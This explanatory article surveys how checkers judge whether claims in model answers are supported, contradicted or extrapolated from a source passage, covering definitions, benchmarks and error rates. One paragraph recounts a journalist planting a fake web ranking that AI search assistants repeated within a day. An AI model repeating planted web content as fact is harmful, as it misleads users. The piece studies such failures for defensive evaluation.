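# Detecting contradiction versus extrapolation in answers grounded in a source passage

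## What it means to check an answer against a source passage

Checking an answer against a source passage means deciding whether the passage supports each claim in the answer. The task exists because language models, the programs behind chatbots, often work from documents as well as from memory. For example, someone uploads a contract and asks about the notice period, or a search assistant fetches a few web pages and writes a reply from them, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The answer should be based on the text, and usually most of it is, but it can also include a date or a cause that appears nowhere in the text, written as fluently as the rest.

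A second program, the checker, looks for such intrusions. It takes the passage and the answer and labels each claim, or checkable statement, in the answer. A claim is supported if the passage gives enough information to conclude that it is true. It is contradicted if the passage and the claim cannot both be true of the same matter, and extrapolated if the passage neither supports nor contradicts it. Contradicted and extrapolated claims are both unsupported.

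FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) is a test set of 1,719 cases, each consisting of a document, a user's request and an instruction to rely on the document alone. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for such a strict rule. If a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support, the answer should come from the company's current policy document, because plans differ and change, and what a model learned about them in training may be wrong.

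### Faithfulness and factual correctness

An answer is faithful if the passage supports every claim in it. It is factually correct if its claims are true of the world, whatever the passage contains. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the terms this way. Some authors treat the source as the standard of fact, which removes the distinction. The distinction is worth keeping because an answer can fail either test while passing the other.

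An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes on a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. He based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that does not exist, as eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) notes. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking to people who asked, as Germain recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. An answer that puts Germain first agrees with the page, so a checker that has only the page should pass it. The same problem can arise without deception, when a passage that was accurate when written goes out of date.

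An answer can be true but unfaithful to its source passage. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a passage in which water has a smell, so an answer calling water odorless is true but contradicts the passage. A true claim may also be missing from the passage. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gives an example using a short written brief about a location. One claim in the answer gets the number of restaurants wrong, although the brief puts it at 79. Another correctly names the neighbourhood, which the brief doesn't name. That paper's benchmark therefore records where a claim came from separately from whether it is right.

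An experiment by Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, shows how much the choice of standard matters. A human annotator labelled 900 model-written answers for factual correctness, and the researchers then had several language models label the same answers. When the instruction asked for something close to faithfulness, one of those models, GPT-5.4, rejected 381 answers that the human had accepted and accepted 4 that the human had rejected. When the same model labelled the same answers under an instruction that asked for factual correctness, the figures were 76 and 47. The reference texts were short answer keys, which leave almost any elaboration unsupported, so the gap would probably be smaller with a full passage.

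"Hallucination" can mean a false statement or one that is unfaithful to the source, depending on the author. "Faithfulness" can mean agreement with a source, but it is also used in research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *GRACE* (2026) separates the two, since a model can describe its reasoning accurately and still contradict its source.

### A running example

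The following passage is invented:

> The clinic tested the drug in 120 adults with migraine. After 12 weeks, 54 of them reported fewer attacks. No children took part.

Suppose that an answer based on it contains five claims, also invented.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than half of the participants reported fewer attacks" | Supported | 54 of 120 is 45% |
| "The clinic tested the drug in 210 adults with migraine" | Contradicted | The passage gives 120 |
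| "The drug reduces migraine attacks in adults" | Extrapolated (overgeneralized) | The claim turns one group's reports into a general effect |
| "The clinic opened in 1988" | Extrapolated (added) | The passage contains nothing on the clinic's history |
| "The drug was tested on people with a neurological disorder" | Depends on the rule | The step from migraine to neurological disorder takes outside knowledge |

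The third claim is the easiest to accept by mistake. The passage reports what 54 people noticed after 12 weeks and mentions no comparison group that went without the drug, so some of them might have improved anyway. Such a claim is overgeneralized, meaning that it gives something in the passage a wider scope or greater certainty. Language models often produce claims like this. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models tested generalized more broadly than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

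The claim about 1988 is an added claim because it concerns something the passage does not discuss. The neurological claim is harder to classify. Readers who know that migraine is a neurological disorder will accept it, but that knowledge does not come from the passage. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates what a document implies by itself from what it implies when combined with world knowledge, and calls a claim fabricated only if the document implies it in neither way. By that standard, the neurological claim is not fabricated, but it counts as unsupported under the document-only rule of Yu and colleagues.

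Distinguishing contradicted claims from extrapolated ones is useful mainly because they need different repairs, though both are unsupported. The passage gives the right number of participants, so an editor can change 210 to 120. It contains nothing that would confirm or correct 1988, so someone has to find another source, hedge the claim or delete it. The overgeneralized claim can be cut back to what the passage supports, which is that 54 of 120 adults reported fewer attacks.

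Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, observed this difference in a working system. A model answered cardiology questions from memory, a checker compared each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines, and the model rewrote the claims that the checker refuted. The researchers then reviewed the refuted claims by hand. Of 59 distinct claims that actually contradicted the guidelines, 38 were correct after the rewrite. Another 18 were right according to some outside source, and the guidelines did not directly contradict them. Only 3 of those became clean corrections, while 11 were weakened until the checker no longer flagged them. Masimov and colleagues call that outcome "safe" but add that it "erodes content". Eighteen claims is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect, because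 the guidelines contained no better version of the claims to replace them with.

Deleting an unsupported claim can also remove supported information. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried several repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. One answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the 15 years and gave no arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it removed only the date. In another answer, rewriting replaced the wrong name of a settings section with the correct name from the source. Across all the flagged answers, deletion kept an average of 64.3% of the text and rewriting kept 80.1%, but the rewritten answers also retained more content that automatic judges rated as unsupported.

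### The steps of a check

Most checkers go through four steps: they split the answer into claims, find the evidence for each, give a verdict, and combine the verdicts.

The first step is to divide the answer into claims, each of which gets its own verdict. The commercial checker documented in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as one claim. Given a text about the film *Titanic*, it finds no supporting citation for the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", even though Winslet did star in it. If each actor had been a separate claim, the one about Winslet could have been supported. RT4CHART, the checker that Yu and colleagues built, uses a language model to break each sentence into self-contained claims. The model is given the answer without the passage, so that the passage cannot influence how the claims are worded, and it must preserve negations, quantities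 and expressions of doubt. Dropping "fewer than" from the first claim in the running example would turn a supported claim into a contradicted one.

Finding the evidence is trivial in a three-sentence passage. For long documents, checkers search for relevant fragments or work through the text in chunks, and they can miss evidence that is spread across several of them. Checking the claim that fewer than half of the participants improved requires the total of 120 from one sentence and the 54 who improved from the next, so a checker that retrieves only the second sentence can't calculate the proportion. Yu and colleagues show the same problem with a subscription policy. In their example, the claim that verified new users can extend a free trial by seven days depends on three sentences that never fall into the same chunk, so it appears unsupported when each chunk is checked separately. RT4CHART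 then rereads the full text, combines the three sentences and changes the verdict to supported.

Three kinds of checker can produce the verdict. Similarity scores measure how alike the claim and the passage are, in their words or in numerical representations of their meaning. Entailment classifiers are models trained to classify whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another. Language-model judges are general-purpose models prompted to give a verdict on the claim, given the passage. Any of them may return fewer than three verdicts. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the documentation of a widely available metric, has an example in which the passage gives Einstein's birthday as 14 March 1879 and the answer gives it as 20 March. That claim is marked "No", as an invented detail about Einstein's childhood would be.

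How the verdicts on individual claims are combined changes the result a good deal. RT4CHART labels the whole answer contradicted if any claim is contradicted, and unsupported if no claim is contradicted but at least one is extrapolated. Ragas instead divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. Under RT4CHART's rule, the five-claim answer about the clinic is contradicted because one number is wrong. Under the Ragas formula, it scores 1/5, or 2/5 if the neurological claim is judged supported, and the wrong number lowers the score by the same amount as the remark about 1988.

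This kind of fraction also favors short answers. An answer containing only the claim that fewer than half improved would score a perfect 1 while omitting nearly everything a reader might want. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that the ranking of models reversed once the score also required them to cover the relevant facts. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, instead treats leaving something out or declining to answer as unhelpful but not unfaithful, since it invents nothing. That definition is sensible as long as someone also measures helpfulness.

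### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Many checkers first compute a score, such as the estimated probability that the passage supports the claim, and then compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker flags every claim whose support score is below 0.5.

It can then go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a flag on a supported claim. A miss is an unsupported claim that goes through without a flag. Two ratios describe how often each happens:

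- Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. False alarms lower it.
- Recall is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all unsupported claims. Misses lower it.

Take the running example under the document-only rule, so that four of the five claims are unsupported. A checker that flags the claims about 210 adults, about 1988 and about fewer than half has made two correct flags and one false alarm, and has missed two claims. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall 2/4. (*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* uses "precision" for something else, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, which is a property of the answer and not of the checker.)

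Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their checker's flags with human annotations on 6,921 claims, 1,206 of which the annotators had marked as wholly or partly unsupported. The checker gave each claim a support probability and flagged those that scored below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the checker miss fewer unsupported claims but wrongly flag more supported ones.

| Threshold | Flags | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
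|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 1,098 | 254 | 0.464 | 0.789 |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 171 | 0.401 | 0.858 |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 108 | 0.331 | 0.910 |

Going from 0.10 to 0.90 caught 146 more unsupported claims but raised 1,119 more false alarms. Some of these apparent false alarms may well be real errors that the original annotators missed. The annotations come from a data set called RAGTruth, and Yu and colleagues report that when other annotators reviewed 408 of its answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

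Precision and recall each mean little without the other. In tests by Yu and colleagues on those 408 answers, a commercial checker from Vectara had a precision of 1.000, so every answer it flagged contained something unsupported. But its recall was 0.269, so it missed nearly three quarters of the faulty answers. RT4CHART had a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718.

False alarms can introduce errors when a system acts on them. In the cardiology study, only 284 of the checker's 606 flags were on claims that contradicted the guidelines. The claims it marked as refuted included 75 distinct ones that agreed with the guidelines, and rewriting made 15 of those wrong.

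Misses are harder to count because they are among the claims the checker accepted, which usually far outnumber those it flagged. Estimating precision requires rereading only the flagged claims, but estimating recall requires reading accepted ones too. Masimov and colleagues had a physician read 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, and five were clinically wrong. The sample deliberately included claims that a second model had disputed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated the error rate among all accepted claims at 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Since the checker had accepted 14,274 claims, that rate implies it missed about 450 errors.

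## Definitions of supported, contradicted and extrapolated claims

Counting false alarms and misses requires first deciding which claims are supported, and logic can make that decision exact. Let D be the source passage and s a claim. D ⊨ s, read as "D entails s", means that s is true in every possible situation in which D is true. ¬s is the negation of s, and ⊭ means "does not entail".

| Verdict | Condition | In the situations where the passage is true, the claim is |
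|---|---|---|
| Supported | D ⊨ s | true in all of them |
| Contradicted | D ⊨ ¬s | false in all of them |
| Extrapolated | D ⊭ s and D ⊭ ¬s | true in some and false in others |

The migraine passage contains only a few facts, so it is true in many possible situations. In all of them, 54 of the 120 adults reported fewer attacks, so the claim that fewer than half did is supported. The claim that the trial had 210 adults is contradicted because it is false in all of these situations. The claim that the clinic opened in 1988 is extrapolated because it is true in some and false in others.

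The claim about the 210 adults contradicts the passage only if both concern the same trial. If the clinic had also run a second, larger trial, both could be true, so the definition of a contradicted claim needs the words "of the same matter".

### Why "not supported" is weaker than "contradicted"

The passage D does not support the claim s (D ⊭ s) if s is false in at least one situation where D is true. D contradicts s (D ⊨ ¬s) only if s is false in every such situation. A consistent passage therefore supports none of the claims it contradicts, but it neither supports nor contradicts many others.

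A passage can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. The passage supports neither "The clinic opened in 1988" nor its negation, "The clinic did not open in 1988". If lack of support were the same as contradiction, the passage would contradict both sentences, even though one of them must be true.

Instructions for checkers differ on whether to flag a claim merely because the reference doesn't support it. One prompt that Valjakka and colleagues gave their models defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support. Under another of their prompts, absence from the reference is explicitly not contradiction, and the model should flag a claim only if it contradicts the reference or includes a verifiably false detail.

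Language models can treat absence as negation also when they write. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models describe restaurants and bars from structured records with fields such as wifi and outdoor seating. Some models treated an empty field as a "no". The researchers counted the resulting statements as baseless, since the records marked actual negatives with "No" or "False". In the notation above, the models had inferred D ⊨ ¬s from D ⊭ s.

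The same definitions apply to claims with several parts. A claim that joins two statements with "and" is supported only if both are supported, and it is contradicted if either is contradicted. If the passage reports that the clinic tested the drug in 120 adults but doesn't give its opening year, the claim "The clinic tested the drug in 120 adults and opened in 1988" is extrapolated. If the claim had 210 instead of 120, it would be contradicted.

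The definitions fail if D is inconsistent. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give an example that tests two revisions of a Wikipedia paragraph against the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision gives 40,625 cases and the other 40,627. No possible situation makes both true, so under the definition the two together entail every claim and its negation. Bao and colleagues removed self-contradictory passages from their benchmark. Jenkins and Cardei instead collect supporting and refuting passages separately for each claim, which seems better for a working system because a search can easily return sources that disagree.

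### Where the three labels come from

The three-way split comes from research on textual entailment, also called natural language inference. Data sets in this field pair a premise with a hypothesis and label each pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", which correspond to supported, contradicted and extrapolated. The premise is typically a single sentence, so what counts as D is rarely in doubt.

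*FEVER* (Thorne et al., 2018) uses a similar split for fact-checking. Its 185,445 claims are labelled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Here D is Wikipedia rather than a single passage, and annotators chose NotEnoughInfo for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. The page on the riots places them in Los Angeles County, and another page identifies that county as the most populous. The claim is supported when D includes both pages, but would be extrapolated if D were only the first.

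FEVER's standard of proof is also looser than entailment. Annotators judged whether the selected sentences gave "strong reason to believe" that a claim was true, or stronger reason to believe that it was false. Thorne and colleagues urged caution in cases such as "Shakira is Canadian". They recommended NotEnoughInfo unless there was more explicit evidence than a description of her as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships.

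In summarization research, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made a different distinction. Their paper, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, sorts unfaithful content by where its material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not in the document. In one example, a news article reported that Zac Goldsmith had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that his main rival was likely to be Sadiq Khan. A model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". They class this error as intrinsic because Khan and the mayoralty are both in the article.

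The example shows that the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction is not the same as the contradicted/extrapolated one. Maynez and colleagues note that the article "does not confirm" that Khan was a former mayor. It doesn't rule this out either, since former mayors can stand again, so the claim is intrinsic and extrapolated. Another summary called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article. But the article gives his first name as Zac, so "Nigel Goldsmith" is arguably contradicted.

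Some later papers kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination but changed their meanings. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, and *HalluGuard* (2025) still use "intrinsic" for claims that contradict the source and "extrinsic" for claims that can't be verified from it. *HalluGuard* gives the example of a passage about Apple shares hitting record highs that briefly valued the company at $900 billion. The claim that the shares fell sharply is intrinsic, and the claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets partly drove the rise is extrinsic. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead define extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data. *HalluLens* also counts as intrinsic any claim that contradicts the input or lacks support in it, which would make the iPhone X claim intrinsic. A reported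 rate of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a split much closer to the logical one and introduced this sense of the word "extrapolatory". They studied search engines that write an answer and cite web pages for it. They call an answer attributable if the cited reference fully supports it, contradictory if it contradicts the reference, and extrapolatory if the reference lacks the information to validate it.

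Their contradictory example is an answer that puts Germany's unemployment rate for 2020 at 4.31%, while the reference gives 3.81%. In their extrapolatory example, someone asks for the highest price of a gallon of regular gas in the US in 2022, and the answer is $6.34, in California. The reference gives a national average of $4.865 and mentions that gas costs more than $5 in ten states. It is clearly relevant, and an average of that size is compatible with $6.34 in California, but it contains no figure for California. (The annotation guidelines in the paper's appendix swap the definitions of "extrapolatory" and "contradictory", although the worked examples below them have the right labels.)

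Yue and colleagues also relabeled older data sets for use as training data, and some of the new labels are inaccurate. They labeled summaries with mostly intrinsic hallucinations as contradictory, which is wrong for cases like the "former London mayor". One summarization data set had only the labels "correct" and "incorrect", and they labeled all its incorrect summaries as extrapolatory, including any that contradicted their source. A model trained on these examples is therefore given inconsistent labels for contradiction and extrapolation.

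### Two senses of "extrapolation"

Yue and colleagues call a claim extrapolatory whenever the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. In ordinary use, extrapolating is narrower and means extending something known beyond the evidence, as when someone continues a line on a graph past the last data point. Authors use both senses, often without specifying which.

*RankJudge* (2026) describes a generator of tests for language-model judges. It includes a prompt that lists "unsupported extrapolation" and "invented details" as separate things to mark as ungrounded. The prompt presumably uses "extrapolation" in the narrow sense, because a sense that covered everything the context leaves open would already include invented details. The judge must also accept "reasonable inferences" as grounded, and has to decide without further guidance where a reasonable inference ends and an extrapolation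 begins.

Niu and colleagues make a similar distinction without using the word "extrapolation". They label fabricated details with no support in the source as evident baseless information, and text that goes beyond the source with "inferred details, insights, or sentiments" as subtle baseless information. The second category is close to extrapolation in the narrow sense.

In the running example, "The clinic opened in 1988" is extrapolated only in the wide sense. It is an added claim, and nothing in the passage could have been stretched to produce it. The overgeneralized claim, "The drug reduces migraine attacks in adults", is extrapolated in both senses, as is "The drug reduces migraine attacks in children". The passage mentions children only to exclude them from the trial, which leaves the drug's effect on them open.

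A checker has to detect these two kinds of extrapolation differently. A search of the source for evidence about 1988 finds nothing, which is a strong hint that the claim goes beyond the source. A search for evidence about the drug's effect finds a sentence that closely resembles the claim, so the checker has to notice how much further the claim goes. A person or model told to look for "extrapolation" may find only one kind unless the instructions define the word.

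### VeriGray's finer classes

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* introduces VeriGray, a benchmark that sorts the sentences of model-written summaries into seven classes. Its definitions use E for world knowledge and E ∪ D for world knowledge and the document taken together. E excludes knowledge of the language, such as what words mean, which counts as background to every document.

| Class | Condition | Example |
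|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation and state in s has an equivalent in D | The summary restates a report about the opening of a jet's black box in Moscow |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but something in s has no such equivalent | The summary remarks that this is "not the first time" a championship went to a host without bidding; the document only mentions an earlier case |
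| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The summary credits one fighter with the eighth title defense that the document credits to the opponent |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | The summary has a golfer tie a record with two holes-in-one; the record in the document is for five by all players in a day |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | The summary has Jack Nicklaus winning the Masters six times; the document mentions only six green jackets |
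| Ambiguous | Different readings fall into different classes | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the year may date the protests or the move |
| No-fact | s states no fact | "would you like to learn more?" |

Under this scheme, "The clinic tested the drug in 120 adults" would be explicitly supported. The claim that fewer than half reported fewer attacks would be implicitly supported, because checking it takes a calculation. The claim about a neurological disorder, which had no settled verdict before, becomes out-dependent if the classification of migraine counts as knowledge of the world rather than of the word's meaning.

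The condition for out-dependent claims covers two cases. In the first, world knowledge supplies a missing step and the passage supplies the rest, as with the neurological claim. In the second, world knowledge entails the claim by itself. If the clinic did open in 1988, the claim that it did is out-dependent even though the passage contributes nothing to it, because adding the passage cannot undo the entailment. If the clinic opened in some other year, the same claim is fabricated. A reader therefore cannot tell from the passage alone whether such a claim is out-dependent or fabricated.

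VeriGray's definitions also allow world knowledge to support a claim but not to contradict it. For example, the passage rules out "None of the participants had a neurological disorder" only when combined with medical knowledge. VeriGray has no class for this case, so under a strict reading of its definitions the sentence is fabricated, though most readers would probably call it a contradiction.

The definitions also assume that the document D does not conflict with world knowledge E. Without this assumption, a document that says water has a smell would contradict E, and together they would entail everything, so any invented claim the document left open would count as out-dependent. However, the assumption means that the formal scheme doesn't cover sources that are false or out of date, such as the invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists.

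### How the label schemes correspond

*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the CAQA benchmark, which labels evidence as supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. Evidence is partially supportive if it lacks some of the facts needed for the answer. In the paper's example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, and the cited text puts Ledger in the film without naming his role. The answer is extrapolated if treated as a single claim, but splitting it gives a supported claim that Ledger is in the film and an extrapolated claim that he plays Patrick.

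CAQA's contradictory label requires only that the evidence lead to a different answer. In its example, the answer says that George Pal directed a production called *Puppetoons*, while the citation says that Arnold Leibovit directed *The Puppetoon Movie* in 1987. These could be two different works, so both statements could be true. Hu and colleagues also treat "irrelevant" as equivalent to Yue and colleagues' "extrapolatory", which does not fit the California example, where the reference is on topic but lacks the figure.

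FaithBench, a benchmark by Bao and colleagues, separates unwanted hallucinations from benign ones, which a reader would accept because world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports them. A third label, questionable, covers cases where people may disagree. An unwanted hallucination is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it. It is extrinsic if it is not factual and the passage neither supports it nor allows a reader to infer it, so a true addition is never extrinsic.

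| Scheme | Supported | Contradicted | Extrapolated | Imperfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, by Thorne and colleagues | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo | D is Wikipedia, and "strong reason to believe" is weaker than entailment |
| Maynez and colleagues | No hallucination | Intrinsic, in part | Extrinsic, mostly; intrinsic, in part | Intrinsic errors need not contradict the document |
| Yue and colleagues | Attributable | Contradictory | Extrapolatory | Close fit, but the converted training data are rough |
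| CAQA, by Hu and colleagues | Supportive | Contradictory, mostly | Irrelevant; partially supportive | A different answer need not be a conflicting one; partial support mixes two verdicts; relevant but insufficient evidence has no clear place |
| RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues | Text without a mark | Evident conflict; subtle conflict, in part | Evident and subtle baseless information | Subtle conflict includes changes of implication or severity |
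| FaithBench, by Bao and colleagues | Consistent | Unwanted, intrinsic | Unwanted, extrinsic; benign, mostly | Benign may include true claims that contradict the passage; questionable has no fixed verdict |
| VeriGray, from *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* | Explicitly and implicitly supported | Contradicting | Fabricated; out-dependent | Ambiguous depends on the reading; no-fact gets no verdict |

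Benchmarks disagree most about which claims are contradicted and which are extrapolated, so their contradiction rates are hard to compare. The *Puppetoons* answer would count as a contradiction in CAQA but not under the strict definition. There is less disagreement about which claims are supported, though outside knowledge causes some there too. One passage in FaithBench mentions the 46th Booker Prize, and a summary dates the prize to 2014. FaithBench's annotators all accepted the summary as consistent, but *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* reclassifies it as out-dependent because the passage does not give the year.

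### A proposal to label kinds of support

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that the word "supported" hides differences in how answers relate to their source. They gave four commercial systems a short report on a fictional company, Acme, containing the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million", and asked for Acme's revenue in the second quarter of 2025. A binary check would pass all four answers. One system repeated the figure alone, another quoted it with the words around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth answered that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which implicitly equates revenue with total revenue and may not match what the person asking meant.

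Sarkar and colleagues worry that a plain "supported" label discourages people from asking how the source supports a claim. They propose replacing the single label with a set of relations between a statement and its source. Candidates include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on an extra assumption. Given "The cat sat on the mat", the answer that the cat is able to sit is a deduction. The answer that an animal sat on the mat depends, in their analysis, on the assumption that a cat is an animal. An interface could show these labels next to each statement to help readers see which ones deserve a closer look.

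The proposal subdivides the supported verdict and also widens it, because a claim can have inductive support without being entailed, which makes it extrapolated in the logical sense. "The drug reduces migraine attacks in adults" might well be labelled as inductively supported, since the trial is weak evidence for it. The cat example shows a second difference. VeriGray's definitions treat word meanings as background to the document, so "an animal sat on the mat" would simply be supported under them.

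Sarkar and colleagues have not yet built the scheme. They plan to collect candidate relations from linguistics and philosophy and keep those that trained annotators can reliably tell apart and that matter to readers. They acknowledge that labels for assumptions could multiply, because one can describe almost any inference as resting on an unstated premise. They also leave open how to label a statement when parts of the source conflict. No one has yet tested whether readers would check answers more carefully with such labels, but the Acme answers suggest that "supported" covers statements that need quite different amounts of scrutiny.

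## Cases on the border between contradiction and extrapolation

Often a passage and a claim conflict only if the reader assumes something that neither states. The claim is a contradiction if the reader makes that assumption and an extrapolation otherwise, so two annotators can reach different verdicts without misreading the passage.

### Whether the claim is about the same event

The claim that the clinic tested the drug in 210 adults looks like a plain contradiction of a passage that gives 120. The argument for that verdict has four premises:

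1. The passage describes a trial with exactly 120 adults.
2. The claim describes a trial with exactly 210 adults.
3. Both describe the same trial.
4. A trial has only one total number of adult participants.

If all four hold, the passage and the claim cannot both be true. Without the third, the claim is extrapolated.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explain why no simple rule settles the third premise. In their example, one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific, and the other puts the sinking of a boat in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but not if they describe two different ones. Annotators who never assume a shared event will find contradictions only between very general statements. But if they always assume one, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed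 to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event fits both.

Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem in their data set, SNLI, by having workers read the caption of a photo and write further captions that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the same photo. Both sentences in a pair therefore describe one scene. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced a data set covering many other kinds of text and reported the surprising result that its annotators agreed about as often as SNLI's had. People seem to share a sense of when two sentences concern the same event, even if that sense is hard to write down.

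de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, propose a default: matching descriptions refer to the same thing unless there is clear evidence that they do not. They also loosen the definition of contradiction, so that two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". By this standard "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat.

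Whether two reports contradict each other also depends on how often that kind of event happens. In one pair of texts, the first reports that a bombing near Beiji killed five Iraqi soldiers on a Friday, and the second reports that gunmen near Adhaim killed three on a Saturday. Attacks in Iraq were frequent at the time, so the texts probably describe two different events and don't contradict each other. But a text that places President Kennedy's assassination in Texas does contradict one that places it in Washington, because it happened only once.

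An answer based on a passage is normally a reply to a question about that passage, so the default assumption that both describe the same thing should be strong. The passage therefore contradicts the claim about 210 adults unless something points to a second trial. The default is weaker if a search engine chose the passage, because it may have found the wrong trial.

The fourth premise can fail too. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, point out that "Mozart was born in Salzburg" conflicts with "Mozart was born in Vienna", while "Mozart visited Salzburg" and "Mozart visited Vienna" are compatible, because a person has only one birthplace but can visit many cities. The researchers searched statements from 117 million web pages for conflicts over facts that should have only one value, and most of the apparent conflicts turned out to be consistent. Salzburg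 is in Austria, so a person can be born in both, and two people called John Smith can have different birth years. Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, reports that human annotators disagreed over whether Hollywood is equivalent to Los Angeles and East Jerusalem to Jerusalem.

### Whether a list is complete

Suppose a passage reads "Ahmed, Brandt and Costa sat on the trial's safety board", and an answer states that Diaz sat on it. The answer contradicts the passage if the list is complete, but extrapolates from it if the list names only some of the members. "The members were" would suggest a complete list and "the members included" a partial one, but the passage has neither cue.

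General knowledge sometimes determines whether a claim contradicts a text. de Marneffe and colleagues pair a text in which the Channel Tunnel runs from England to France with the claim that it connects France and Japan. They label this a contradiction because a tunnel connects only two places. By contrast, if a text names one buyer of food, the claim that someone else buys food does not contradict it.

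Annotators face a similar choice when a passage doesn't mention something. Thorne and colleagues recommended NotEnoughInfo for "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence describes her only as Colombian. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later fact-checking data set that includes tables, calls that verdict "forced and unnatural", since the Wikipedia article gives no reason to believe that she could be Canadian. The objection has some force for nationality, which a biography would normally mention. It goes too far as a general rule, because a passage rarely gives any reason to believe an added claim, such as the claim that the clinic opened in 1988. An annotator should treat an unmentioned claim as contradicted only if the passage would almost certainly have mentioned it had it been true.

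### Numbers that almost match

In an example from Yue and colleagues, someone asks for the average salary of a software engineer at Amazon. The answer, citing the job site Indeed, gives $131,930, while the reference gives $132,147, a difference of less than 0.2%. Yue and colleagues label the answer contradictory, but GPT-4, which they were testing as a judge, accepted it because the figures are "very close".

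One way to test the contradictory label is to round the passage's figure to the precision of the claim and compare the two. An answer of "about $132,000" would pass. But the passage's $132,147 rounds to $132,150 at the nearest ten, so rounding can't explain the claim of $131,930, and the label is justified if both figures come from the same estimate.

The figures in the answer and the reference may not conflict. The reference was last updated in April 2023 and uses data from the preceding 12 months, so Indeed's average presumably changes over time. If the answer's figure comes from an earlier version of the page, both figures could be right and the claim is extrapolated. But the answer cites this reference for its figure, so "contradicted" still seems the better verdict.

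The rounding test allows an answer to be less precise than the passage, but not more precise. If a passage says "about 120 adults", the claim that there were 118 is extrapolated. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a checker for single sentences, has a stricter rule that measurements must match the document exactly. Taken literally, this rule would also reject a rounded figure such as "about $132,000", which seems too strict for most purposes.

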